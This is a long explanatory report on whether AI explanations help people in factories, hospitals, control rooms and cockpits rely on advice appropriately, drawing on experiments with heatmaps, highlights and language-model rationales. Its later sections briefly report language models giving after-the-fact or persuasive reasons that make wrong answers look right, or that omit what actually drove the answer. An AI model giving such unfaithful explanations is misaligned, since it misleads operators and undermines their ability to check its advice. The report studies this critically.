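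Trust is an attitude, and it can differ from what people do. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, point out that someone may distrust a system but have to use it, or trust it only because it agrees with them. They reviewed 22 studies that measured behaviour. Attempts to improve reliance, including explanations, helped in seven studies, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices.

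People can also be satisfied with an explanation that doesn't help them. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 20 students written explanations of an AI's answers to visual puzzles. The students rated their understanding at 4.1 out of 5 on average, but when the AI was wrong, they found the correct answer only 16.2% of the time.

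### Circuit boards at a Siemens factory

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, tested explanations on people doing a close copy of their normal job. In the summer of 2021, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, each had 35 minutes to inspect 200 images of circuit boards and approve or reject each board. Of the 200 boards, 28 had a defect such as a missing component.

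Every worker saw a picture of a faultless board and an AI quality score from 0 to 100, where a score below 90 suggested a defect. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap that marked where the inspected board seemed to differ from a faultless one, much as the Boxberg dashboard marked sensors that differed from normal operation.

The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good boards a worker approved and the share of defective boards the worker rejected. A worker who approved every board would score only 50%, even though most boards were good.

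| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 95.6% |
| Defective boards found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 92.9% |
| Right advice followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Wrong advice overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 0% |

The heatmap helped workers whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, and they took about five seconds per board with or without the heatmap. Of the workers with heatmaps, 73.1% did better than the AI alone.

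The published rates imply that the AI was wrong on five of the 200 board images. An average worker without a heatmap therefore caught about four of its errors but overruled it on about 13 boards where it was right. With a heatmap, the average worker caught nearly all five errors and wrongly overruled the AI on about three boards. Most of the improvement came from workers rejecting correct advice less often.

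This also means that the result for wrong advice depends on five images. The percentages are consistent with 26 workers with heatmaps missing 4 of 130 chances to correct the AI, and 22 workers without heatmaps missing 15 of 110. That is good evidence about these workers and these five errors, but other errors could have given a different result. The evidence on right advice is firmer because it comes from 195 images.

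The workers did not know how accurate the AI was. If the factory had told them that it was right on 97.5% of such images, the group without heatmaps might have overruled it less often and closed part of the gap. A plant considering heatmaps could test this cheaper alternative first.

### Chest X-rays

The same paper includes a second experiment, from early 2024, in which 113 US radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. All of them saw an AI score, and some also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy was 83.8% with the heatmap, 79.1% without it and 82.2% for the AI alone.

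The heatmap helped the radiologists accept correct advice, which they followed 82.1% of the time with it and 72.4% without it. But they overruled wrong advice less often with the heatmap, 50.8% of the time compared with 57.7%. The AI was again wrong on only five images, so that drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that the heatmap helped the radiologists catch the AI's mistakes.

The published rates can also be turned into the number of errors an average radiologist made:

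| | Score only | Score and heatmap | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesions missed (of 7) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2 |
| Clear X-rays flagged (of 43) | 14 | 10 | 3 |

With the heatmap, radiologists raised fewer false alarms and missed no more lesions. They made about twice as many total errors as the AI but scored slightly higher on balanced accuracy, because that measure gives each of the seven X-rays with lesions far more weight than each clear one. This weighting is reasonable if a missed lesion is much worse than an unnecessary scan.

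### Highlights in a simulated chocolate factory

Real heatmaps sometimes mark the wrong place, and the average results from Siemens do not show what happens when they do. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (Müller, Reindel and Stadtfeld, 2023; journal publication 2024) describes two experiments on this problem. In each, 30 participants from a university pool looked for a faulty bar among 81 chocolate bars in a mould. They first read a message stating whether the AI had found a fault. In half of the experiment, a red box also marked the fault's supposed location.

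The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control when the message or the box was wrong. The second experiment used only faults that were hard to see and allowed five seconds per mould. Its error rates were:

| Situation | Share of trials | Errors without box | Errors with box |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI finds the fault, box in the right place | 46.7% | 32.7% | 1.9% |
| AI finds the fault, box in the wrong place | 10% | 29.3% | 54.1% |
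| AI misses the fault, no box | 10% | 43.1% | 50.9% |
| No fault, AI agrees, no box | 23.3% | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| No fault, AI reports one, box on a good bar | 10% | 9.5% | 6.7% |

Only the differences in the first two rows are statistically significant. Across all trials, the boxes cut errors from 24.3% to 12.5%, because most boxes were in the right place. If all five situations had been equally common, the boxes would have barely changed the error rate.

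The misplaced boxes could lead participants to reject correct advice. The AI was right that the mould contained a fault, but participants checked the marked bar, found nothing wrong with it and often concluded that the whole mould was fine. Eye tracking supports this account. With a misplaced box, participants spent 1.6 seconds searching the rest of the mould instead of 2.6, and they looked at the real fault in 53.6% of trials instead of 74.9%.

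The same habit helped when the AI reported a fault that didn't exist. Participants looked at the marked bar, saw that it was good and moved on. They were one second faster than without the box, with no significant change in errors. The box could not help when the AI missed a fault, because the AI had found nothing to mark.

A plant can use these figures to estimate how accurate its highlights need to be. Among moulds where the AI detects a real fault, a correct box prevents about 31 errors per 100 and a misplaced one adds about 25. The boxes would therefore do more harm than good only if more than 55% of them were misplaced. The estimate assumes that people would keep responding in the same way, but they would probably start to ignore boxes that were wrong so often. It also leaves out the possibility that the faults people miss because of misplaced boxes are the most expensive ones.

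### Puzzles, logic questions and hospital shifts

Two newer papers provide evidence from outside engineering. In an experiment by Cohen and colleagues, published in April 2026, 27 students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a grid of shapes. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either a written argument or a heatmap. They could change their answer each time.

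| | Alone | After the AI's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The explanation made the students more confident but no more accurate. Their accuracy had already risen when they saw the AI's answer, without a rise in confidence. When the AI was wrong and a student had initially disagreed with it, accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation.

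The sample was small, and the design may understate what explanations can do. The students saw the explanation only after deciding whether to accept the AI's answer, and they may not have wanted to change their minds again. However, a separate experiment with 100 students, who saw everything at once, also found no significant gain in accuracy from adding explanations to the AI's answer.

Logic questions from the US law school admission test gave the opposite result. Eighty students answered ten questions each with an AI that was right on six of them. They got 72.5% right with written explanations from ChatGPT-5, compared with 48.5% with only the AI's answer and 60% for the AI alone. With explanations, they accepted more of the AI's right answers (89.2%, up from 62.5%) and corrected more of its wrong ones, though still fewer than half (47.5%, up from 27.5%).

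The October 2026 study by Rollwagen and colleagues, in which hospital planners often misread forecasts of staff absences, also tested explanations of advice. The software proposed six changes to a shift plan, such as giving a nurse a day off. Some proposals came with a short reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". The 16 participants accepted an average of 4.50 of the six changes when given reasons and 4.44 when not, and their confidence was almost the same either way.

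The reasons did change where participants looked. The average share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 19% to 24%, while the share spent on the shift plan fell from 73% to 65%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that participants had less need to check the plan themselves. But the plan contained the staffing numbers that would confirm or contradict the reason, so participants may also have checked it less than they should have. The study did not score whether each proposed change was a good one, so it cannot show whether they checked enough.

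### Results across many experiments

These mixed results are consistent with earlier research. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference to how well people did with AI.

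That finding is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. The analysis compared results across experiments with different tasks, people and AI systems, and the effects varied greatly. Large benefits and harms could also cancel out to an average close to zero, as they did when the chocolate researchers weighted all five situations equally. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and more to the choice of task and the division of work, but the Siemens result is a good reason not to shift attention away from explanations.

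Vaccaro and colleagues' clearest finding is that people working with an AI usually beat both the AI and people alone when people were better at the task, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

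*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) explains part of this mathematically by deriving conditions under which a person and an AI together outperform either alone. When the AI is more accurate than the person, and the person never changes an answer they agree on, the condition is the one given earlier, that overruling the AI must correct more errors than it creates. The paper checks this against seven sets of medical decisions in which clinicians answered first, saw the AI's advice and then decided. Clinicians and AI together outperformed either alone in only three of the seven.

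In the other four sets, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their own counts suggest that clinicians more often made the opposite mistake of refusing good advice, as the Siemens workers without heatmaps did. In those four sets, clinicians kept a wrong answer despite right advice 1,339 times, but gave up a right answer for wrong advice only 169 times.

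An explanation could be valuable for helping people accept correct advice, even if it never helped them catch an error. But accepting every recommendation would then work at least as well, so the case for keeping a person in the decision depends on the errors that person can catch.

### Does cheap checking explain the differences?

The main account of why results differ is that explanations help only if they let people verify the advice, though Guo and colleagues dispute this. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For an operator, the useful version of the account is that an explanation should help when it points to something they can quickly compare with what they see or know.

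| Experiment | What people could check the explanation against | Effect on decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | A picture of a faultless board | Better with right and wrong advice |
| Chest X-rays | Their own reading of the same image | Better with right advice only |
| Chocolate, box on the fault | The marked bar | Far fewer errors |
| Chocolate, misplaced box | The marked bar | More errors |
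| Visual puzzles | The shapes, for a written argument | No gain in accuracy |
| Logic questions | The text of the question | Better with right and wrong advice |
| Hospital shifts | Staff numbers in the plan | Same acceptance, quality not scored |

The circuit board task fits this account well, because a worker could look at the marked spot, compare it with the reference picture and see whether a component was missing. People without factory experience could evidently do this too. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the task with people recruited online, the heatmap raised balanced accuracy by 6.3 percentage points, almost as much as the 7.7 points for the factory workers. In an X-ray, a heatmap shows where to look, but deciding whether a faint shadow is a lesion is still difficult.

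The difference between the puzzles and the logic questions also fits, because a written argument is easier to compare with a text than with a grid of shapes. But the two experiments used different AI models, and the explanations may have differed in quality. Explanations by human experts raised accuracy on the logic questions only to 55.5%, although readers could check those against the text too. An explanation that readers can check is not enough if it is hard to follow or doesn't address their mistake.

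Research on language models gives the account some further support. The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations alone increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticed contradictions in the explanation. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, and finds that raising a justification's score requires information from outside the model. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) shows the danger of explanations that merely sound good, since the written explanations it tested increased reliance largely on wrong predictions.

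The misplaced boxes in the chocolate factory show that an easy check can make decisions worse. Checking the marked bar was quick, but it tested the AI's reason and not its conclusion. An operator in the control room could make the same mistake. If the column's forecast depends mainly on the analyser and the operator finds that the analyser is faulty, the forecast is no longer well supported, but the product may still be about to breach its limit. The operator needs to check the product itself, for example with a laboratory sample.

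It is also easy to decide after an experiment whether its explanations were checkable. None of the experiments in the table varied how hard the explanations were to check while keeping everything else the same. Researchers could do this with the column by telling every operator that the forecast depends on the analyser, then showing some of them a recent laboratory result on the same screen and making others telephone for it. If the account is right, operators with the result on screen should refuse more of the wrong advice without refusing more of the right advice. A third group should see the laboratory result without the explanation, because the result might be all that operators need.

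### Which explanations have real operators tested?

The evidence is uneven across the four kinds of content that an explanation can supply:

| Content | Closest test of decisions by people in the job | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs behind the advice | 48 Siemens workers inspecting images | Control room operators have rated displays or predicted forecasts, but nobody scored their operating decisions |
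| Predicted effects | None; the early-warning experiment used students | Decisions about a recommendation, with and without its predicted effects |
| Assumed conditions | None; the eight GridOptions users saw no poor advice | Advice that depends on a condition that isn't met |
| Grounds for confidence | Pilots in the 2006 icing experiment | A similar test in a plant or grid control room |

Even the Siemens experiment differs from control-room work. A circuit board doesn't change while the worker looks at it, any defect is usually visible, and rejecting one board has no effect on the next. The column operator has to judge how the process will behave, which no image shows, and each action changes the conditions for the next decision. The Siemens result supports showing operators where to look, but it gives little reason to expect that a list of influential inputs will help them judge a forecast.

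Engineers are developing explanations for real process recommendations faster than anyone is testing them. *Explaining Process Control Optimisation Recommendations via GradientSHAP and Implicit Differentiation* (Darm, Alpturk and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for a high-pressure grinding roll, a machine that crushes material between two rollers. The method calculates how much each of 22 inputs affected the recommended settings, and a language model turns the scores into text. These scores are closer to an operator's question than scores for a forecast, because they explain the recommended action. The researchers collected feedback from domain experts, which can reveal confusing or implausible explanations but can't show whether operators would reject the recommendations they should reject. Control room simulator studies such as *Managing the unexpected* (2025) are closer to operators'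 real working conditions, though they mostly use students.

Good AI systems make few errors, which makes it hard to test whether operators catch them. If an AI is wrong 2.5% of the time, as at Siemens, an operator has to judge about 400 recommendations to see ten wrong ones. That is possible with images that take five seconds each, but not with a column that takes an hour to respond. Researchers therefore have to include more errors than operators would normally see. Cohen and colleagues, for example, chose questions on which the AI was wrong 40% of the time. Such a test may make participants more suspicious than they would be at work, so it could overstate how many errors operators would catch after months of mostly sound advice.

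## When should an explanation appear, and how much of it?

A complete explanation of the steam cut, with its inputs, effects, assumptions and grounds for confidence, could fill a page. An engineer can study that page the next day, but an operator doesn't have time to read it during an alarm flood, when alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. If 30 alarms arrive in ten minutes, the operator has 20 seconds for each, and reading just 150 words takes about 40 seconds.

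The operator doesn't need the whole page at once, because different parts become useful at different times:

| | Before acting | While the effect develops | In later review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Should I cut the steam? | Is the cut working? | Was the advice good, and why did the AI give it? |
| Time available | Seconds to a few minutes | About an hour for the column | Days |
| Useful content | The action, its main reason, the time left before the limit, any doubtful reading or failed assumption | The predicted path beside the actual readings, and how to reverse the cut | All the inputs, the rejected options, the operator's decision and the outcome |

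The review record takes none of the operator's time if the software saves it automatically, but the software has to save it when it gives the advice. If engineers retrain the model a week later, they can't use the new version to find out why the old one recommended the cut.

### Advice in a simulated formaldehyde plant

AI advice can save time by replacing a long procedure with a short one. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested this in a simulated formaldehyde plant. They compared 23 people who had on-screen procedures with 25 who also had AI recommendations.

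The comparison belongs to a larger experiment. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment data*, describe the published dataset of 92 participants, aged 21 to 61 and 25 on average. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino. The four groups had increasing support:

- paper procedures and no ranking of alarms by priority
- paper procedures and ranked alarms
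- on-screen procedures and ranked alarms
- on-screen procedures, ranked alarms and AI recommendations

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared the last two. *Managing the unexpected*, a 2025 analysis of all four, reports 23 people in each group. Every participant worked through three faults, in sessions of 15 to 18 minutes. In one, the automatic pressure control on a methanol tank failed, and the participant had to adjust the nitrogen flow by hand. In another, the main nitrogen supply failed and the backup started slowly. The hardest was a cooling fault that came with an alarm flood. Only a field operator could repair it, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

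The recommendations came from an influence diagram, a network of probabilities that links measurements, possible faults, actions and outcomes. The researchers based much of it on the plant's physical equations. To detect a fault, the software looks for readings that don't fit together. For readings ε₁ to εₙ, it calculates

conf = log [ P(ε₁) × … × P(εₙ) / P(ε₁, …, εₙ) ]

A positive result means the readings occur together less often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose automatic control is on 90% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 10% of the time, but the two coincide only 1% of the time. The result is log(0.09/0.01), which is positive, so something is wrong. The software then adds a possible fault to the list and calculates again. If a valve fault has a probability of 1%, and all three occur together 0.9% of the time, the result is log(0.0009/0.009), which is negative, so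 the fault accounts for the strange combination.

Next, the software predicts the plant's state over ten one-minute steps and looks for the actions with the highest expected utility, given the cost of outcomes such as the tank collapsing. The diagram works with ranges, so in the pressure scenario it recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A reinforcement learning agent, trained to keep measurements close to their targets, narrowed this to 5.6. A second paper on the experiment, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), adds that, as a safeguard, participants see only the diagram's range if the agent's figure falls outside it.

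The panel showed the fault, its possible consequences and the actions needed immediately. A standard procedure also includes troubleshooting and monitoring. The short version therefore saved time largely because participants did not have to diagnose the fault themselves.

### Faster action, with uncertain effects on awareness

These are the average times from the start of the fault:

| Scenario | Action | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
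|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control fails | Switch nitrogen to manual | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| | Set the nitrogen flow | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply fails | Switch nitrogen to manual | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| | Switch to the backup | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Cooling fault with alarm flood | Switch cooling water to manual | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |

The advice clearly sped up the first reaction in the two simpler scenarios. The results don't show how much the explanation contributed, because the AI group received advice, a diagnosis and an early warning together. The panel could identify a fault before any alarm sounded, which gave that group a head start. No scenario included deliberately wrong advice, so the experiment also can't show whether participants would have noticed it.

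Overall workload, measured by a questionnaire after each scenario, did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the questionnaire's six parts, only frustration was lower with AI. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also point to a lower heart rate, but that difference was borderline (p = 0.05 on one test and 0.09 on another), and they did not adjust for differences between individuals. Their conclusion that the advice reduces workload is stronger than these results justify.

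Mietkiewicz and colleagues also warn that the advice may reduce situation awareness. When researchers questioned participants during the scenarios, the AI group scored significantly lower on monitoring and intervention, though not on planning. Participants' self-ratings afterwards showed no significant difference. The researchers suggest that the AI group relied too much on the advice, while people who worked through the procedures took longer but learned more about the situation.

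That is plausible, but the groups didn't answer the questions at the same time. Amazu and colleagues report that researchers questioned the other groups mainly at the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, and the AI group right after specific actions. In the pressure scenario, the fault began after one minute, and the average participant in the AI group switched to manual control less than two minutes later. If a question followed that switch, this participant had seen much less of the fault than someone questioned at the 6th minute. The timing could therefore explain some of the difference.

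Abbas and colleagues report lower awareness with AI in their results section but an increase in their abstract and conclusion, which makes the finding harder to interpret. Within the AI group, people who followed the recommended values more closely tended to have higher awareness scores. This correlation is weak evidence against the idea that following the advice reduced awareness.

Eye tracking does show a change in attention during the first critical alarm, when participants with AI looked more at the suggestion than at the procedure. The hospital planners' attention had shifted in a similar way.

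### What went wrong in the alarm flood

Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend following the normal procedure when there is time for it and using the AI when there isn't. Their results only partly support this, because the AI did not significantly improve reaction time or overall performance during the alarm flood, when participants were under the most pressure.

Abbas and colleagues found that the AI group's accuracy fell in the flood and its perceived workload rose. The fall in accuracy may be partly an artefact. They measured accuracy against a fixed value from the written procedure, so a participant who followed advice that changed with the plant could have scored badly. But the advice was also hard to follow. The recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, and a button blinked whenever it changed. A written reason for each new value could have been out of date before a participant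 finished reading it.

When advice changes this often, an operator might do better to get one explanation of the overall aim, such as keeping the reactor below a certain temperature, and leave the individual adjustments to an automatic controller. Abbas and colleagues similarly suggest either automating the response in such cases, with the operator's approval, or leaving it entirely to the operator.

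The nitrogen supply scenario shows another risk of explaining too early. The software first diagnosed a fault in the control valve. Ten seconds later it checked again, found that the problem persisted, and identified the main supply instead. A detailed explanation shown immediately would have been a convincing account of the wrong fault. It would help to label early diagnoses as provisional and to hold back the details until a second check confirms the diagnosis.

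### Helping pilots before there is any advice

An explanation can also come before the recommendation, by helping people understand the situation while nothing is wrong. *Beyond Recommendations*, published in November 2024, tested this with 32 professional pilots from four German airlines. Each flew three emergencies in a simulator and chose an airport to divert to. Eight pilots used each version of a tablet tool:

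- **Baseline:** a table of nearby airports, with weather, runways and remaining fuel
- **Recommendations:** the same table, with up to three airports recommended once an emergency occurred, and coloured highlights where an airport failed or barely met a criterion
- **Continuous support:** highlights of possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight, adjusted to the emergency, but no recommendations
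- **Both:** highlights in normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency

The researchers expected recommendations to make pilots reason backwards, starting from the proposed airport and looking for reasons against it. They expected pilots with continuous support to reason forwards, from the situation to an option of their own.

In the scenario designed to expose overreliance, Hamburg airport closed and the tool's first choice was Hanover. The tool ignored the other aircraft diverting from Hamburg, which would soon fill Hanover. These are the numbers of pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic:

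| Version | Pilots |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendations version differed significantly from the baseline (one-sided p = 0.02), and that result would not be significant after a standard correction for testing three versions. The gap between recommendations and continuous support could easily be due to chance. The study is therefore fairly good evidence that recommendations can narrow pilots' thinking, but weak evidence that continuous support prevents this narrowing.

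Before the flights, the researchers told all the pilots that the AI considered only what the table showed. Six of the eight pilots in the recommendations group still overlooked the traffic. Evidently, someone can know a tool's limits in general and still not think of the relevant one an hour later. A "diverted traffic not included" note beside Hanover might have worked better, though the study didn't test one.

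Pilots given only recommendations decided no faster than those given only continuous support. After an engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner than the baseline group, those with continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and those with both 119 seconds sooner. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than those with recommendations alone, though the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.073). In that emergency, six of the eight pilots with both used the recommendation to confirm an airport they already had in mind, compared with two of the eight with recommendations alone. The other six pilots with recommendations alone had more checking to do.

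Pilots could not always use what they had prepared. They spent several minutes dealing with the engine failure, and by then the aircraft had moved. Before Hamburg closed, most had prepared for an urgent landing, which wasn't what they needed. The tool's highlights could also mislead, because it marked slightly wet runways in red. This drew some pilots away from Berlin even though they considered its runway safe.

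The two approaches need different explanations. When a recommendation arrives without warning, the explanation should help the operator find an objection quickly, so it should show the best alternative and what the calculation left out. Continuous support must explain the situation in small pieces, because it has no conclusion to justify, and highlight only what deserves attention. For the column, throughout the shift, the display could show how close the product is to its limit and whether the feed is getting heavier. By the time the AI recommended less steam, the operator would know most of the reasons. Continuous support should work better for slow drift than for a sudden equipment failure.

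### A decision history for training and review

The designers of Agent Mallard, an experimental air traffic control system, plan to keep most of its reasoning off the controller's screen. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (January 2026) describes that reasoning. When Mallard predicts that two aircraft will come too close, it sorts the conflict into one of 36 classes by the aircraft's vertical movement, direction and speed, then tries standard solutions in order of preference, such as moving both aircraft to parallel lanes or sending one lower.

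After each attempt, Mallard simulates the whole sector again. If a solution creates a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too, combining up to three changes. If that fails, it goes back and tries a different solution. With five solutions available for each conflict, it could test up to 155 plans (5 + 25 + 125) before stopping, and the cycle repeats every few seconds.

The decision history links each conflict to its class, the solution Mallard chose and the changes to the aircraft's plans. Controllers and instructors could replay it step by step after a training session to see how one conflict led to another and whether they would have chosen the same solution. The designers also want to collect controllers' preferred solutions and the reasons for them, and use these to extend Mallard's list. They argue that this much detail would be an "unnecessary cognitive burden" in routine work,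 so the routine display would show only plans, instructions and alerts unless the controller asked for more.

This division is sensible, but the designers have only built prototypes of the two displays and have not yet measured how well either works with controllers. The division also doesn't fully cover cases where Mallard finds no safe plan. Mallard then moves both aircraft to unoccupied flight levels and alerts the controller, who needs more than the routine display but has no time to replay 155 attempts. One line naming the aircraft that blocked the other solutions would probably be more useful than either display.

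### Layers, requests and forced reflection

Layered displays put a short explanation on top and keep the details underneath. They add little time before a decision, and workers in a 2026 manufacturing study wanted this order. But much depends on the top layer, because operators may never open the others. In the formaldehyde plant, participants with AI opened fewer of the detailed process screens. Abbas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the advice simplified the task. It could equally mean that people check less when a short answer is available.

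Explanation on request has the same weakness, because someone who believes wrong advice has no particular reason to ask about it. Checking also takes time. Abbas and colleagues compared one participant who used both the AI's advice and the written procedures with another who relied on the AI, and the one who used both took longer to recover the plant. A comparison of two people proves little, but delay matters in any emergency. Operators should be able to ask for details, and the software should also show the relevant ones automatically when an assumption fails or an instrument looks faulty. In the column, a warning about the analyser should appear on the top layer even if all other details of the forecast are hidden.

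Forced reflection makes people think before they see the advice, usually by asking for their own decision first or making them wait. *Beyond Recommendations* cites earlier experiments, including one by Buçinca and colleagues from 2021, in which it reduced overreliance but made the systems less pleasant to use. People also get no help while they make the first decision. Some of the pilots proposed the method themselves, and one compared it to a captain who keeps quiet about a preferred airport so that the first officer can reach an independent view.

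The pilots' behaviour offers a little support. When Hamburg closed, three pilots in the recommendations group ignored the tool's proposals and thought for themselves. Two of those three considered the traffic at Hanover, and none of the other five in the group did. But the three chose to reflect, and people who choose to do so may be more careful anyway.

Deciding first may also make people reluctant to change their answers. Campagner and colleagues analysed decisions by clinicians who had answered before seeing the AI's advice. Where the AI was more accurate, the clinicians mostly erred by keeping their own wrong answers. There was no comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so it is unclear how much of this came from answering first.

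Whether there is time for a pause depends on the process. If the column operator spends two minutes on an independent judgement, the product returns within its limit after 16 minutes instead of 14. In the formaldehyde plant's pressure scenario, participants had to keep a safety switch from activating within seven minutes of the first alarm, so the same pause would use more than a quarter of the time. Forced reflection therefore suits slow decisions that are hard to reverse, and the software should skip it when a limit is close.

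The question should also be quick to answer. The column's software could show the current trends and ask whether the product will exceed 0.90% in the next hour if nobody acts. The operator would answer yes or no, then see the AI's forecast. Engineers would also need these saved answers to run Guo and colleagues' test of whether operators have information that the model lacks.

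## Can a language model write the explanation?

A language model can put an explanation into plain sentences and answer follow-up questions about it, which a chart of scores can't do. Engineers use language models for this in two main ways. In one, another system chooses the action and the language model puts that system's numbers into words, as in the method that turns attribution scores for a grinding roll into text. In the other, the language model gives both the advice and the reasons. *Large Language Models for Control* (2025) studies systems of this second kind, in which the model receives a goal, consults past data or a prediction model, and outputs control commands with short rationales.

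A language model that writes up another system's results can add a claim that the results don't support. Suppose the tray temperature has a score of +0.25 in the column's forecast. The model could correctly write, "The forecast is higher because the tray reads hotter than normal." The sentence "The hot tray is raising the heavy components" sounds almost the same, but the score doesn't support it, because the score only measures how the temperature reading affects the forecast.

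Engineers can reduce such errors by limiting what the model receives. In *Automating Cause-Effect Specification with Knowledge Graphs and Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o mini wrote texts for operators from a knowledge graph, a database of how equipment, faults and actions relate. For each text, the model received only the fault, the equipment involved and the required action. A qualitative check found no invented equipment or failures, although any error in the database would still have reached the operator.

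The power equipment maker GE Vernova arrived at a similar design at two gas power plants, as Fu and Gabriel (2026) report in *Deploying a Control-Logic LLM Assistant in Air-Gapped Power Plants*. Their first prototype used an AI model to reconstruct a plant's control logic from a 6,979-page printout, and only 51% of the connections it found were right. Controls engineers then told them that the design software could export the same information directly. Fu and Gabriel recommend that conventional software retrieve the evidence, while the language model interprets the question and explains the result.

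### Reasons that did not produce the advice

When a language model gives both the advice and the reasons, the reasons may have had no part in producing the advice. The model writes one word or part of a word at a time, so reasons that come after the recommendation can't have led to it. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes such reasons as plausible narratives that fit the output, not as insights into how the model reached it.

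Asking for the reasons first helps somewhat, because the steps a reasoning model writes before answering can influence its answer. But those steps may still leave out something present in the model's internal activity, as the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 showed.

Suppose a language model recommends the steam cut and gives a heavier feed as the reason. Its input also includes the shift log, which shows that the last three shifts cut the steam. The operator can confirm that the feed is heavier, but the model may have copied the earlier shifts. To test for this, engineers can remove those log entries and run the model again. The stated reason was incomplete if the recommendation disappears. They can also replace the feed reading with a normal one. If the model still recommends the cut, the heavier feed wasn't necessary for the recommendation.

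Some evidence suggests that a model's reasons can be only loosely connected to its answer. In 2024, *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful* found that models asked to explain a wrong answer could make it look right, often by reframing the question or selecting details. In May 2026, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* had GPT-4o predict outcomes and explain them in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive language. The instruction changed how convincing the text was, but the prediction was the same in all three versions for 56 of 58 cases in one dataset and 55 of 58 in the other. A reader therefore can't use the strength of the argument to judge the prediction, though this doesn't prove that the reasons were false.

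Whether a reason is true matters more to an operator than whether it produced the advice. A heavier feed is useful evidence about the column either way. But confirming the reason doesn't confirm the advice, as the misplaced boxes in the chocolate experiment showed. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (2025) describes a language model that recommended a procedure in steps of 5% with 30-second holds. An operator would need to know whether the 30 seconds came from a simulation of the reactor, a written procedure or similar text in the model's training data.

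### How FaultExplainer writes a diagnosis

Khan, Nahar and colleagues (2024), in *FaultExplainer*, combined statistical fault detection with a language model. They used the Tennessee Eastman Process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark since 1993. It has 41 measured variables and 12 that the control system can adjust. The software works as follows:

1. **Learn normal operation.** Principal component analysis finds the main patterns in which the plant's readings vary together.
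2. **Detect a fault.** The software measures how far the current readings are from normal along those patterns. It reports a fault when six readings in a row exceed a threshold that normal operation should exceed only 1% of the time.
3. **Select the variables.** It calculates how much each variable contributes to the distance and passes the top six to the language model, with their changes from normal.
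4. **Add a description of the plant.** This explains the equipment and flows, and which variables the control system can adjust.
5. **Write the diagnosis.** The language model proposes three possible causes and describes how each would have produced the six changes.

The distance in the second step is

T² = Σ_i t_i² / λ_i

where *t_i* is the position of the current readings along pattern *i* and *λ_i* is the usual variance along it. Variable *j* contributes

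C_j = x_j × Σ_i (t_i × p_ji / λ_i)

where *x_j* is the variable's standardised reading and *p_ji* is its weight in pattern *i*. The contributions add up to T². Khan and colleagues put the false alarm rate at one in a trillion, but this assumes that successive readings are independent. In a slow process they aren't, so false alarms would be more common.

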